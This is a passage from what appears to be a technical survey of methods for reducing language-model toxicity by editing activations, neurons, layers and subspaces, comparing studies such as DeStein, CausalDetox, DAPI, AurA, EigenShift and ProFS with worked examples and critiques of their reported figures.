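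Leong and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations per prompt. Toxicity probability fell from 38.2% to 17.5% for harmless prompts and from 84.2% to 62.5% for toxic ones. The perplexity of the continuations rose from 11.3 to 13.1 for harmless prompts and from 11.9 to 13.8 for toxic ones. Most of the effect came from the middle and upper layers, and leaving out the edits in the lowest 16 of 36 layers changed little.

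DExperts, which adjusts token probabilities with two extra fine-tuned models, reached lower figures of 10.0% and 42.2%. Leong and colleagues suspected that the automatic classifier they had trained favored DExperts. When three people compared 50 pairs of continuations, they judged toxification reversal less toxic in 18.8% of cases and more toxic in 9.4%, with ties in the rest. The raters agreed only fairly well, so the comparison doesn't settle which method produces less toxic text.

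DeStein, the method of Li and colleagues, computes its directions once in advance. It takes the mean difference at every attention head over 20 pairs and weights it by how well a linear classifier, or probe, can separate toxic from non-toxic text at that head. In the notation used above, the edit is

h′ = h − a · r · d

where r is the probe's accuracy on pairs held out from its training. Li and colleagues compared it with earlier methods on 10,000 prompts, half of them toxic.

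| Method on GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.557 | 56.7% | 27.3 | – |
| Toxification reversal | 0.360 | 23.5% | 40.7 | 73% |
| DExperts | 0.270 | 8.9% | 74.4 | 246% |
| DeStein | 0.203 | 6.1% | 37.8 | 14% |

DeStein's results were strong for 2024. It beat both rival methods on toxicity and perplexity, and using a direction computed in advance added little running time. On LLaMA2-13B, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 53.0%, as did further training on non-toxic text.

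Weighting the heads by probe accuracy made almost no difference. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.203 with these weights and 0.207 with one common weight for all heads, at the same perplexity. One likely reason is that a probe that guesses is still right half the time, so a useless head gets at least half the weight of a perfect one. Editing only the half of the heads with the best probes gave 0.262, against 0.315 for the worst half. But editing the worst half also raised perplexity less, so part of that gap may reflect a weaker edit.

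### Choosing heads by their effect

Wang and colleagues developed CausalDetox in response to the problem that a readable head may have no influence on the output. They rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature Z that is either on or off, this is

PNS = P(the text would be non-toxic with Z off, and toxic with Z on)

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, and a head's output is a vector rather than a switch. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They train a small neural network to compress the outputs of all heads into 32 numbers, which stand in for shared influences such as topic and style. Then they fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from one head's output z together with those 32 numbers c:

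predicted toxicity = β₀ + β·z + γ·c

A head scores highly if β·z varies a lot between texts, adjusted for how β·z covaries with γ·c. The method then shifts the highest-scoring heads, often 36 out of about 1,000, along their difference of means.

The score still comes from a regression on recorded activations, so calling it "causal" assumes that c captures everything that matters. Switching heads off tests their influence more directly. On LLaMA-3-8B, switching off the 36 heads with the highest PNS scores lowered average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209 and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Switching off the 36 heads with the most accurate probes lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5. This suggests that the heads chosen by PNS influence toxicity more, and everything else less, than those chosen by probe accuracy.

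The main baseline is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which chooses heads by probe accuracy. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, CausalDetox had lower average toxicity than ITI in all twelve comparisons. The largest gap was 0.053, on Qwen-7B with ParaDetox prompts, where ITI scored 0.435 and CausalDetox scored 0.381. In half of the comparisons, however, the gap is smaller than the spread that Wang and colleagues report for at least one of the two methods, so the consistency of the gains is more convincing than their size.

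The edit lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 51.4% to 46.7% at the setting used for the main results. It also doubled generation time, from 1.35 to 2.72 seconds per prompt. This slowdown is surprising for an edit that adds a fixed vector, and is probably due to the implementation.

A result from Wang and colleagues also supports the premise of a common direction. They computed directions from ToxiGen and applied them to LLaMA-3-8B on prompts from Implicit Hate. Average toxicity fell from 0.299 to 0.216, compared with 0.214 for directions computed from Implicit Hate itself. Both datasets concern hostility toward social groups, so this doesn't show that threats or obscenities share the direction.

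They also tried tailoring the direction to each prompt. The program finds the 256 calibration examples most similar to the prompt, averages their differences with more weight on closer matches, and mixes in a quarter of the global direction. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 0.183 to 0.173, but perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8, so the advantage over one global direction is small at best.

### One direction for each kind of toxicity

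Domain Adaptive toxicity Probe vector Intervention (DAPI) divides toxicity by type. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) argue that a single direction mainly reflects the most common kinds of abuse in its training data. Their training data came from Jigsaw's labelled Wikipedia comments, which include 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats.

They train a linear classifier with five weight vectors, one each for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and toxic comments outside those categories, and use each vector as a direction. The insult and obscenity vectors were at first very similar (cosine similarity 0.76), so they added a training term that penalises overlap. During generation, the program averages the last-layer hidden states of the text so far and picks the direction most similar to that average. If every similarity is negative, it makes no edit. Otherwise, it subtracts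 the chosen direction from the final hidden state, with a strength that varies by token.

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Average toxicity was 0.415 without an edit, 0.224 with a single direction and 0.089 with DAPI, which is 79% lower than without an edit. On FairPrism, another set of prompts, DAPI reduced toxicity by only 37%. The results by category come from a version with fixed strength.

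| Category of prompt | No edit | Single direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity-based hate | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

The rare categories improved a lot, as Cho and colleagues predicted. Insults are common in the training data, but toxicity for those prompts also fell by nearly half, so imbalance can't fully explain the gains. The fifth, general direction is essential, since a version without it scored 0.274, worse than the single direction.

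DAPI edits the last hidden state, which makes it close to a method that changes token probabilities. The model scores all possible next tokens by multiplying its final hidden state h by an output matrix U. After the edit, the scores are

U(h − a·w) = Uh − a·Uw

so choosing direction w lowers or raises each token's score by an amount that depends on the context only through the strength a. One can therefore see which words a direction suppresses. For the threat direction, the closest words include "kill" and "stabbing". For the identity-based hate direction, they are "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT". Subtracting this direction makes the model less likely to mention these groups at all, whether the sentence is hostile or friendly.

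### Sparing harmless text

As the worked example suggests, an edit with a fixed direction and strength also moves hidden states that were already harmless. Li and colleagues found this problem with DeStein. Perplexity rose by 39% after both toxic prompts (from 29.6 to 41.0) and harmless ones (from 24.9 to 34.6). They concluded that the method should be combined with a toxicity classifier.

DAPI does a simple form of this by making no edit when every similarity is negative. When Cho and colleagues switched this rule off and always subtracted the closest direction, perplexity rose from 18.8 to 21.9 and average toxicity rose from 0.089 to 0.145. Unnecessary edits can evidently make a model more toxic as well as damage its writing. The perplexity figures come from Wikitext-2, so they don't show how fluent DAPI's edited continuations are.

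Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no rule with a gradual one that works with many existing edits. At each layer, a classifier produces a number g between 0 and 1 for the current token, and the new state is a blend of the unedited and edited ones. When the edit is a subtraction, this simplifies to

h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·(h − a·d) = h − g·a·d

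so g simply scales the strength. The classifier is a logistic regression trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. With so few examples and thousands of coordinates, it could separate the training sentences by chance patterns, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues first reduce each hidden state to its five main directions of variation. They also train on the average state of a sentence, since nobody has labelled which of its tokens are toxic.

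They combined the gate with ITI and with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which uses the difference of means. They also tested three rival conditional methods. CAST turns the edit on or off by comparing hidden states with a reference direction, MERA scales the edit by the distance from a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that depends on the input. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B under the limits on perplexity and MMLU losses described earlier.

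| Method | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.4% | 10.7 | 74.2% |
| CAA | 14.2% | 11.1 | 73.1% |
| CAA with gate | 9.8% | 11.0 | 73.0% |
| ITI | 18.8% | 11.0 | 72.7% |
| ITI with gate | 13.8% | 11.1 | 72.7% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
| MERA | 15.3% | 11.0 | 72.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 16.3% | 11.1 | 72.7% |

The gate cut the toxicity that remained after CAA by about a third, without doing worse than CAA alone on either measure. CAA with the gate also had lower toxicity than all three competing methods, both here and on the two smaller models tested. The gate isn't always the better choice, because CAST had lower toxicity than gated ITI on this model and a higher MMLU score than any gated method in the table.

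Plain CAA's constant edit can damage text unrelated to the topic it targets. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, then had it continue "Once upon a time". With plain CAA, the model described creating an object in a computer program. With the gate, and at twice the strength, it wrote about an old man who had many children. Plain CAA also failed to stop the model from mentioning bananas after a prompt about them.

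The objection therefore holds for constant edits. Conditional methods overcome much of it, but only as far as their classifier can recognise toxic text. If the classifier labels a harmless sentence about a minority group as abuse, the method will apply the edit at close to full strength.

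## Damping the neurons associated with toxicity

Damping multiplies the activations of individual neurons that respond strongly to toxic text by a number below 1. This is a narrower edit than subtracting a toxic direction, which can change every coordinate of a hidden state. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, AurA (AUROC adaptation).

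### How AurA damps a neuron

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. AurA's score for a neuron is the highest activation it reaches in a sentence, so

AUROC = probability that a random toxic sentence has a higher peak than a random harmless one

with ties counting as half. A neuron with an AUROC of 1 separates the two groups perfectly, and one with 0.5 does no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the neuron tends to peak higher on harmless text.

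The method has three steps.

1. Run the model on 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments from Jigsaw's Wikipedia collection, and record each neuron's peak for each comment.
2. Compute each neuron's AUROC from its 2,500 peaks.
3. Multiply every neuron whose AUROC exceeds 0.5 by α = 2(1 − AUROC), and leave the others alone.

Suppose a neuron peaks at 5 and 2 on two toxic sentences and at 3 and 1 on two harmless ones. The toxic sentence has the higher peak in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs (5 against 3, 5 against 1 and 2 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75. Then α = 2(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, so the edit halves the neuron's value at every token of every later text. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its value, and one with 0.95 keeps 10%.

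Suau and colleagues apply this only to the MLP layers, and they scale each value before it passes through the layer's activation function, a fixed curve that mostly suppresses negative inputs. Halving a value therefore doesn't exactly halve the final activation. With GPT-2's curve, halving an input from 2 to 1 lowers the output from 1.95 to 0.84, a drop of 57%. Scaling at this point makes the edit easy to write into the weights, because multiplying one row of the weight matrix and its bias by α has the same effect.

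### Zeroing, uniform damping and AurA

One simpler edit sets the chosen neurons to zero, and another multiplies them all by the same factor. Suau and colleagues compared all three edits on MPT-7B.

| Edit | Neurons edited | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | Above 1,000 |
| Set to zero | Best number, found by search | 1.1 times lower | +0.06 |
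| Same factor for all | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | Above 1,000 |
| Same factor for all | Best number and factor, found by search | 2.3 times lower | +0.92 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 times lower | +0.34 |

Uniform damping lowered toxicity most, but it requires a search for two settings on each new model. AurA requires no search. It can edit every neuron that scores above 0.5 because it barely changes those just above that threshold. With this many comments, a neuron unrelated to toxicity would typically score within about 0.015 of 0.5 by chance, and AurA would reduce it by 3% or less.

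AurA's headline result was on Mistral-7B, where it cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 (from 0.380 to 0.173) and raised perplexity by 0.72. That was impressive in 2024 for an edit with no settings to tune, but setting a tuned number of neurons to zero on the same model cut toxicity by a factor of 3.7 and raised perplexity by only 0.54. Suau and colleagues suspect that Mistral's gated MLP layers explain the difference. LLaMA-2, the only other model with such layers, also became less toxic with zeroing than with AurA. AurA did better than zeroing on the other five models.

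After editing, Falcon-7B, another open model, lost only about 2 points on average across five general question-answering and common-sense tests, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of this drop occurred because the edited model tended to answer in full sentences, which the exact-match rule counts as wrong. If those answers are accepted, the drop is about 9 points.

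AurA also depends on what its calibration comments contain. Even when Falcon-7B-Instruct was instructed to write toxically, AurA halved its toxicity on average. But it failed on some instructions to be unethical and foolish, probably because Jigsaw's labellers weren't marking those qualities.

### From detecting toxicity to causing it

The reasoning behind AurA is that a neuron with high peaks on toxic text represents toxicity, that such a neuron makes toxic words more likely, and that damping it will make them less likely. As with attention heads, detecting toxicity doesn't establish an influence on the next word. Let t be a toxic direction in the residual stream. In the earlier notation, an MLP layer pushes the stream along t by

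t · (MLP output) = Σ mᵢ (t · vᵢ)

AUROC describes how a neuron's value varies between texts, which helps determine mᵢ. Whether the neuron makes toxic words more likely also depends on t · vᵢ, which AurA does not measure. If a neuron responds to insults by making words such as "apologise" more likely, damping it would make the model more toxic.

Some evidence suggests that many of the chosen neurons matter for generation. Damping random neurons in MPT-7B raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged. AurA also made toxic comments much harder for the edited models to predict, with a median rise in perplexity of 193, while perplexity on Wikipedia barely changed. But these tests cover thousands of neurons at once, so the overall results could still look good if some of those neurons were irrelevant or even helpful.

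Scoring neurons by their peak values causes two further problems. A neuron has more chances to reach a high value in a longer comment, so its AUROC partly reflects length if toxic and harmless comments differ in length. Shaik and colleagues found that only 11% to 23% of neurons in four models had an AUROC above 0.5 on Jigsaw comments, whereas about half would by chance. This could happen if the toxic comments were shorter, though there may be another reason. Peak values also miss neurons that contribute through large negative values, which can occur in gated layers.

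Shaik and colleagues, however, conclude from the same counts that single neurons are unreliable detectors, because most neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 are only slightly above it (in Llama-3.1, 18.6% exceed 0.50 but 7.1% exceed 0.55). They found that whole layers separated toxic from harmless comments better, with an average AUROC of 0.63 against 0.55 for neurons. This objection is more serious for zeroing than for AurA, which reduces the output of a neuron at 0.55 by only a tenth. Some neurons are also much better detectors than the average. The smallest factors in AurA's experiments were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90.

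### EigenShift edits the output layer

Shaik and colleagues raise a stronger objection, arguing that AurA treats neurons that detect toxicity as components that generate it, and that damping these neurons damages the model's understanding of text. Their alternative, EigenShift, leaves the inner layers unchanged and edits the output matrix U, which turns the final hidden state h into token scores.

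Singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, splits U into a sum of simple parts, so that

Uh = Σ σᵢ (rᵢ · h) qᵢ

Here the rᵢ are directions in hidden-state space, at right angles to one another and of length 1. Each qᵢ is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, and σᵢ sets how strongly direction i counts. To find the toxic directions, EigenShift has the model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and uses a classifier to locate toxic tokens. It takes the hidden state just before each toxic token, since that state produced it, and computes

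Δᵢ = mean of rᵢ · h before toxic tokens − mean of rᵢ · h before harmless tokens

It then multiplies σᵢ by a factor α below 1 for the k directions with the largest Δᵢ. The result is the same as if the program had edited the final hidden state:

h′ = h − (1 − α) Σ (rᵢ · h) rᵢ

where the sum runs over the k chosen directions. At α = 0, the edit removes them completely.

This design partly addresses the objection. Every direction in the output layer affects token scores, and the edit can't change how the inner layers process a given text. On three MMLU subjects, LLaMA-2's accuracy changed by at most one point. But Δᵢ is still a difference of means, so it can capture informality along with toxicity.

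The results for different settings on LLaMA-2, which has 4,096 directions, raise more specific doubts.

| Directions edited | Factor α | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 9.28% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.42% | 6.24 |
| 410 | 0 | 9.21% | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 7.27% | 6.76 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 4.71% | 9.84 |

The published reduction of 58% comes from the last row, where the edit removes a quarter of all directions and so is hardly targeted. Reducing 5 directions by a tenth should do almost nothing, yet toxicity in that row is 17% below the unedited figure, so the unedited score may come from a run under slightly different conditions. Measured against the 9.3% in that row, the best setting reduces toxicity by about 49%.

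Removing the 410 highest-ranked directions also worked no better than slightly damping 5 of them. If the ranking had put the most toxic directions first, removing those 410 should have produced much of the benefit. Without a test on 1,024 random directions, it's unclear how much the ranking contributes.

On Mistral-7B, EigenShift lowered toxicity from 9.89% to 4.65% and raised perplexity from 6.26 to 9.89. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), it lowered toxicity only from 8.80% to 8.01%. Shaik and colleagues report a higher TPH score for EigenShift than for AurA on four of five models, but their version of AurA raised perplexity far more than the original did. It raised LLaMA-2's perplexity on Wikipedia to 19.3, compared with 7.96 in Suau and colleagues' paper, and Mistral's to 8.26, compared with 6.96. The two papers report similar perplexities for the unedited models, so different test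 text probably doesn't explain the gap. With the original figures, AurA's TPH score on Mistral would be 68%, against 58% for EigenShift. The two papers measure toxicity differently, so this doesn't show that AurA is better, but it does make EigenShift's lead uncertain.

### Removing the most toxic value vectors

Examining neurons' value vectors is a more direct way to find the ones that generate toxicity. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* reported that DPO leaves the toxic value vectors in place and teaches the model to bypass them. If the model bypassed them only by keeping those neurons' activations low, deleting the vectors should work about as well as DPO.

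In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested such a deletion on GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and ranked all value vectors by their cosine similarity to the classifier's weights. Then they set the activations of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero and ran the models on the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Average toxicity fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 on Qwen3-0.6B.

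They conclude that the remaining vectors can together rebuild toxic content. For example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the first is the toxic direction. The value vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) each have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with that direction, so a search for toxic vectors would probably miss both. But if both neurons have an activation of 1, their value vectors add up to (2, 0), which points exactly along the toxic direction.

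A neuron can also promote toxic output when its activation is negative, because this reverses its value vector. For example, an activation of −2 turns a value vector of (−1, 0), which points away from toxicity, into (2, 0), which points toward it. In both models, Duan and colleagues found apparently harmless value vectors whose top tokens became swear words when the vectors were reversed. Activations can be large and negative in Qwen3's gated layers, which compute each one as a product of two numbers, but they can fall only slightly below zero in GPT-2's simpler layers.

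The small drop after deletion has other possible explanations. The test removed only 0.5% of GPT-2 Medium's roughly 98,000 value vectors, so many weaker toxic vectors may have remained. Attention heads can also write along toxic directions. The result is strong evidence against the idea that a few hundred vectors hold most of a model's toxicity, but weaker evidence against AurA, which selects neurons differently and makes smaller changes to many more of them.

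Duan and colleagues describe their result as consistent with *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Mayne, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which attributes the fall in toxicity after DPO to neuron dynamics. Deletion and training may differ because deleting 500 vectors removes 500 terms from the sum in the formula above, while training can slightly shift thousands of terms, including those that push away from toxicity.

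If concepts are spread over many neurons, single neurons may be the wrong units to edit. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that offers different ones. It approximates a hidden state as

h ≈ b + Σ fⱼdⱼ

where b is a constant vector and the dⱼ are learned directions, usually many more than h has coordinates. Its training keeps most of the feature activations fⱼ at zero for any one token, in the hope that each remaining feature stands for a single concept. An edit can then subtract fⱼdⱼ for the features linked to toxicity. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses sparse-autoencoder features for detoxification. This might avoid some of the mixing found in neurons, but a feature that is active on toxic text could still be only a detector.

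### Editing the layers where toxicity seems to sit

The gap between finding toxicity and removing it also appears when researchers target layers. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, collected 1,298 prompts that look harmless but usually lead GPT-2 XL to write something toxic. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model, to locate the responsible layers.

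1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the program stores its hidden states.
2. The model processes it again with random noise added to the most toxic phrase, which usually makes the original toxic token less likely.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but restores one stored state. The more the probability of the toxic token recovers, the more that state matters.

The MLPs in the first six of the model's 48 layers mattered most. Das and colleagues then used MEMIT, a method for rewriting facts stored in MLP weights, to try to make the model answer the prompts with a stock refusal. They edited either the layers found by tracing or layers chosen at random.

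| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One, found by tracing | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| One, chosen at random | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| Several, found by tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several, chosen at random | 28.6% | 106.1 |

Editing random layers gave lower toxicity than editing traced layers, at almost the same perplexity. The widely quoted drop to 28.6% is partly misleading because some of the edited model's text was nonsense. One continuation kept repeating "provocative prompts", a phrase from the stock refusal. On a sample of 100 prompts, GPT-3.5 rated text from the random multi-layer edit less coherent than text from the traced one (2.73 against 3.29). The single-layer comparison is more convincing because the random figure averages five runs, but it has no separate coherence check.

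Tracing did help when Das and colleagues lowered the probability of the toxic token instead of teaching a replacement. On 100 prompts, making this edit in the traced layers left 22% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102, compared with 19% and 126 for layers drawn at random from the first 15. Tracing therefore seemed to limit the damage but not to reduce toxicity further. All these tests used the prompts that the edits had targeted, so they don't show whether the effects carry over to new ones.

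Two methods from Beniwal and Singh choose layers automatically. Meow2X computes each layer's average activation on toxic prompts and on neutral ones, then adds up the absolute differences across coordinates to score the layer. During generation, it scales down the outputs of the highest-scoring layers, either uniformly or more strongly in layers where a tenth of the neurons account for most of the difference. A layer with large activations tends to score highly even if its relative difference is small.

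Scaling a layer's whole output also weakens everything else the layer contributes. Most settings changed perplexity by less than 10, but full-strength scaling on Llama-3.2-3B raised it from 13 to 135. Beniwal and Singh report an average toxicity reduction of 25%.

TRNE, their permanent edit, selects layers by comparing the gradients that toxic and neutral prompts produce. For each selected layer, let μ_T and μ_N be the average inputs to its output matrix W on toxic and neutral prompts, and let δ = μ_T − μ_N. The new matrix is

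W_new = W − α · δμ_Tᵀ / ‖μ_T‖²

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For an input x, this subtracts δ multiplied by α(μ_T · x)/‖μ_T‖², so inputs that resemble the toxic average receive a larger correction. (As printed, the formula can't apply to an MLP layer, whose inputs and outputs differ in length. The program may use Wδ in place of δ.)

TRNE probably changes neutral inputs too, because toxic and neutral sentences share most of their grammar and vocabulary. Beniwal and Singh expect it to leave neutral inputs unchanged because they would be at right angles to μ_T. But if the toxic and neutral averages were μ_T = (10, 3) and μ_N = (10, 1), for example, the average neutral input would get 103/109, or 94%, of the correction given to the average toxic one. The edit would then behave much like a constant shift, which may help explain why strong settings ruin the model.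 At a moderate setting, TRNE lowered the share of TinyLlama's outputs that PolyGuard rated unsafe from 44.6% to 29.8%, while perplexity rose from 17.6 to 19.5. Beniwal and Singh didn't compare TRNE quantitatively with AurA, so it's unclear whether selecting whole layers improves on damping neurons.

Researchers also disagree about where toxicity is concentrated.

| Source | What it measures | Model | Layers that stand out |
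|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Recovery of the toxic token | GPT-2 XL | First 6 of 48 |
| Shaik and colleagues | Separation of toxic and harmless text | Llama-3.1 | Middle to late |
| Duan and colleagues | Directions that promote swear words | Qwen3-0.6B | Middle |
| Beniwal and Singh (Meow2X) | Difference in average activation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early and last MLP layers |
| Beniwal and Singh (TRNE) | Difference in gradients | Llama-3.2-3B | Late |

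Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, but the studies also measure different things. An early layer can register an offensive phrase that later layers turn into an offensive reply, and both the early and later layers would count as toxic on at least one of these measures. Beniwal and Singh call toxicity "dispersed across components" in their results, but suggest in their conclusion that it is localised.

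## Removing a toxic subspace

If a model's toxicity comes from many neurons acting together, an edit can target their combined output to the residual stream. Subspace methods find several toxic directions and delete the part of a layer's output that lies along any of them.

A single direction may not capture all toxic content, as DAPI's separate results for insults and threats suggested. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (ICLR 2025) gives more direct evidence by ranking directions in GPT-2 Medium by how much the model's hidden states for toxic and non-toxic texts differ along them. The first direction promotes crude obscenities, and the second promotes milder, casual words such as "damn", "kinda" and "stupid". The third and fourth promote words like "disclaimer" and "globalization". Removing only the first direction would therefore leave some toxic content, while removing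 all four would also remove harmless content.

### From contrast pairs to a projection

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), the method from that paper, works through these steps at each layer it edits.

1. Subtract the non-toxic hidden state from the toxic one in each contrast pair, and stack the differences t₁, …, tₙ as the rows of a matrix T.
2. Centre the differences. If μ is the average non-toxic state, replace each tᵢ by tᵢ − (tᵢ·μ)μ/‖μ‖², which removes the part that lies along μ.
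3. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD) of T, the same factorisation that EigenShift applies to the output matrix. The first singular vector u₁ is the vector of length 1 for which Σᵢ (tᵢ·u₁)² is as large as possible, and its weight σ₁ is the square root of that sum. The second does the same among vectors at right angles to u₁, and so on.
4. Keep the first k vectors, form P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_ku_kᵀ, and replace the MLP output matrix W by (I − P)W.

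ProFS centres the data by removing the direction μ rather than subtracting the average row, which is the usual method in statistics. Subtracting the average row would delete the difference the pairs have in common, which ProFS is meant to find. ProFS removes μ because it mostly promotes commas and words like "the", which the model needs in any text. When the researchers skipped this step on GPT-2 Medium, toxicity fell to 9.9% instead of 26.8%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 instead of 32.5, and the model wrote fragments of code.

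As an invented example with three coordinates, let μ = (10, 0, 0), and let two contrast pairs have the differences (2, 3.4, 3.8) and (−1, 4.6, 2.2). Centring sets the first coordinate to zero. The SVD then gives u₁ = (0, 0.8, 0.6) with σ₁ ≈ 7.1, and u₂ = (0, −0.6, 0.8) with σ₂ ≈ 1.4. The two centred differences have the same component along u₁ and opposite components along u₂.

With k = 1, the edit turns any vector z into z − (u₁·z)u₁. For example, a toxic output might be (6, 5, 5) and a harmless one (6, 1, 2).

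| | u₁·z | Part removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 7 | (0, 5.6, 4.2) | (6, −0.6, 0.8) |
| Harmless output | 2 | (0, 1.6, 1.2) | (6, −0.6, 0.8) |

The two outputs are now identical because the projection removes every difference along u₁. Subtracting a fixed vector would have shifted both by the same amount and preserved the difference between them. With k = 2, both would become (6, 0, 0), so too large a k also removes useful content.

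### ProFS's model of a hidden state

ProFS's developers justify the procedure with a factor model, which treats a hidden state as a sum of a few unobserved ingredients. For the toxic and non-toxic texts in pair i,

xᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺μ + Bfᵢ + Cgᵢ + noise

xᵢ⁻ = aᵢ⁻μ + Cgᵢ + noise

The columns of B are toxic directions and those of C are context directions, such as topics. The vectors fᵢ and gᵢ give the amount of each direction, and the numbers aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ give the amount of μ. Subtracting one state from the other cancels the shared context Cgᵢ, and centring removes μ. This leaves only Bfᵢ and noise, so the top singular vectors of the centred differences should roughly span the toxic subspace.

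This works only if the two texts in a pair share a context. ProFS uses the Wikitext-2 pairs described earlier, in which PPLM generated the toxic text, and the two texts often share little more than an opening. In one pair, a sentence about a television advertisement mentions a president's son in one version and a rapper in the other. Some of the "toxic" texts aren't toxic. Differences in topic therefore stay in T, which may be why some singular vectors relate to politics.

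For GPT-2 Medium, a statistical estimator usually gave two or three as the number of directions to keep. The developers chose two for that model and ten for the larger ones. They also tested which of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers to edit.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
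| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model far more toxic, while editing the last ten gave the best toxicity score. The main GPT-2 results match the results for that setting, although the paper's main text gives layer 11 as the starting point.

### Flipped labels and the link to DPO

ProFS's developers describe it as a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one weight matrix W, they show that the first step of DPO changes W in proportion to

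(1/N) Σ (wᵢ⁺(xᵢ⁺)ᵀ − wᵢ⁻(xᵢ⁻)ᵀ)

where wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the output vectors of the next tokens in the toxic and non-toxic texts. Under the factor model, each term mixes toxic directions with noise. DPO averages the terms, so it needs many pairs to cancel the noise, while the SVD picks out the directions they share. With only 50 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity from 48.0% to 30.6%, and DPO lowered it to 47.4%.

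However, the derivation has a gap. The hidden states in the formula are on the input side of W, so a DPO step changes how the layer responds to toxic inputs, whereas ProFS changes what the layer outputs. A measurement on GPT-2 better supports the link between DPO and ProFS. The developers computed the actual first-step gradients and found that the ProFS subspace contained a much larger share of them than of a random matrix. The share grew as they used more pairs, but the measurement covers only the first of many training steps.

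To test robustness, they swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of 500 pairs.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

Algebra almost guarantees this result. Swapping a pair turns tᵢ into −tᵢ, and the SVD depends only on the squares (tᵢ·u)², which stay the same. The average μ may change slightly, but the toxic and non-toxic averages point in nearly the same direction. In the worked example, swapping the second pair would make the average centred difference (0, −0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to the correct direction. An edit based on the difference of means would then fail completely, while the SVD would still return u₁.

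ProFS doesn't depend on the labels because it removes a direction regardless of which end is toxic. But the texts in each pair must differ mainly in toxicity, and the label-flipping test doesn't check this. A pair of two harmless texts would add noise, and if the toxic texts were consistently more informal, the subspace would include informality even if the labels were correct.

The same experiments tested toxification reversal, which reduced toxicity to 27.9%, close to the ProFS result. Toxicity rose to 54.9% in the noise test, but for that test the researchers completely swapped the method's two prefixes, steering the model toward toxic text.

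### GLOSS: one subspace for many layers

Duan and colleagues, who had achieved little by deleting 500 toxic value vectors, accept the idea of a toxic subspace but object to computing a separate one for each layer. They argue that in layers where the signal from toxic texts is weak, the top singular vectors are mostly noise. In Qwen3-0.6B, the top direction promotes swear words in layers 7, 21 and 22, but its top tokens include "ratified" in layer 12 and "Conference" and "Historic" in layer 27.

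These last examples are ambiguous because an SVD can return either u or −u, and the tokens that one promotes are those that the other suppresses. The direction that promotes formal words like "Conference" and "Historic" could promote swear words when its sign is flipped, and a projection would remove the direction whichever sign the SVD returned.

Their method, GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), builds one subspace for the whole model.

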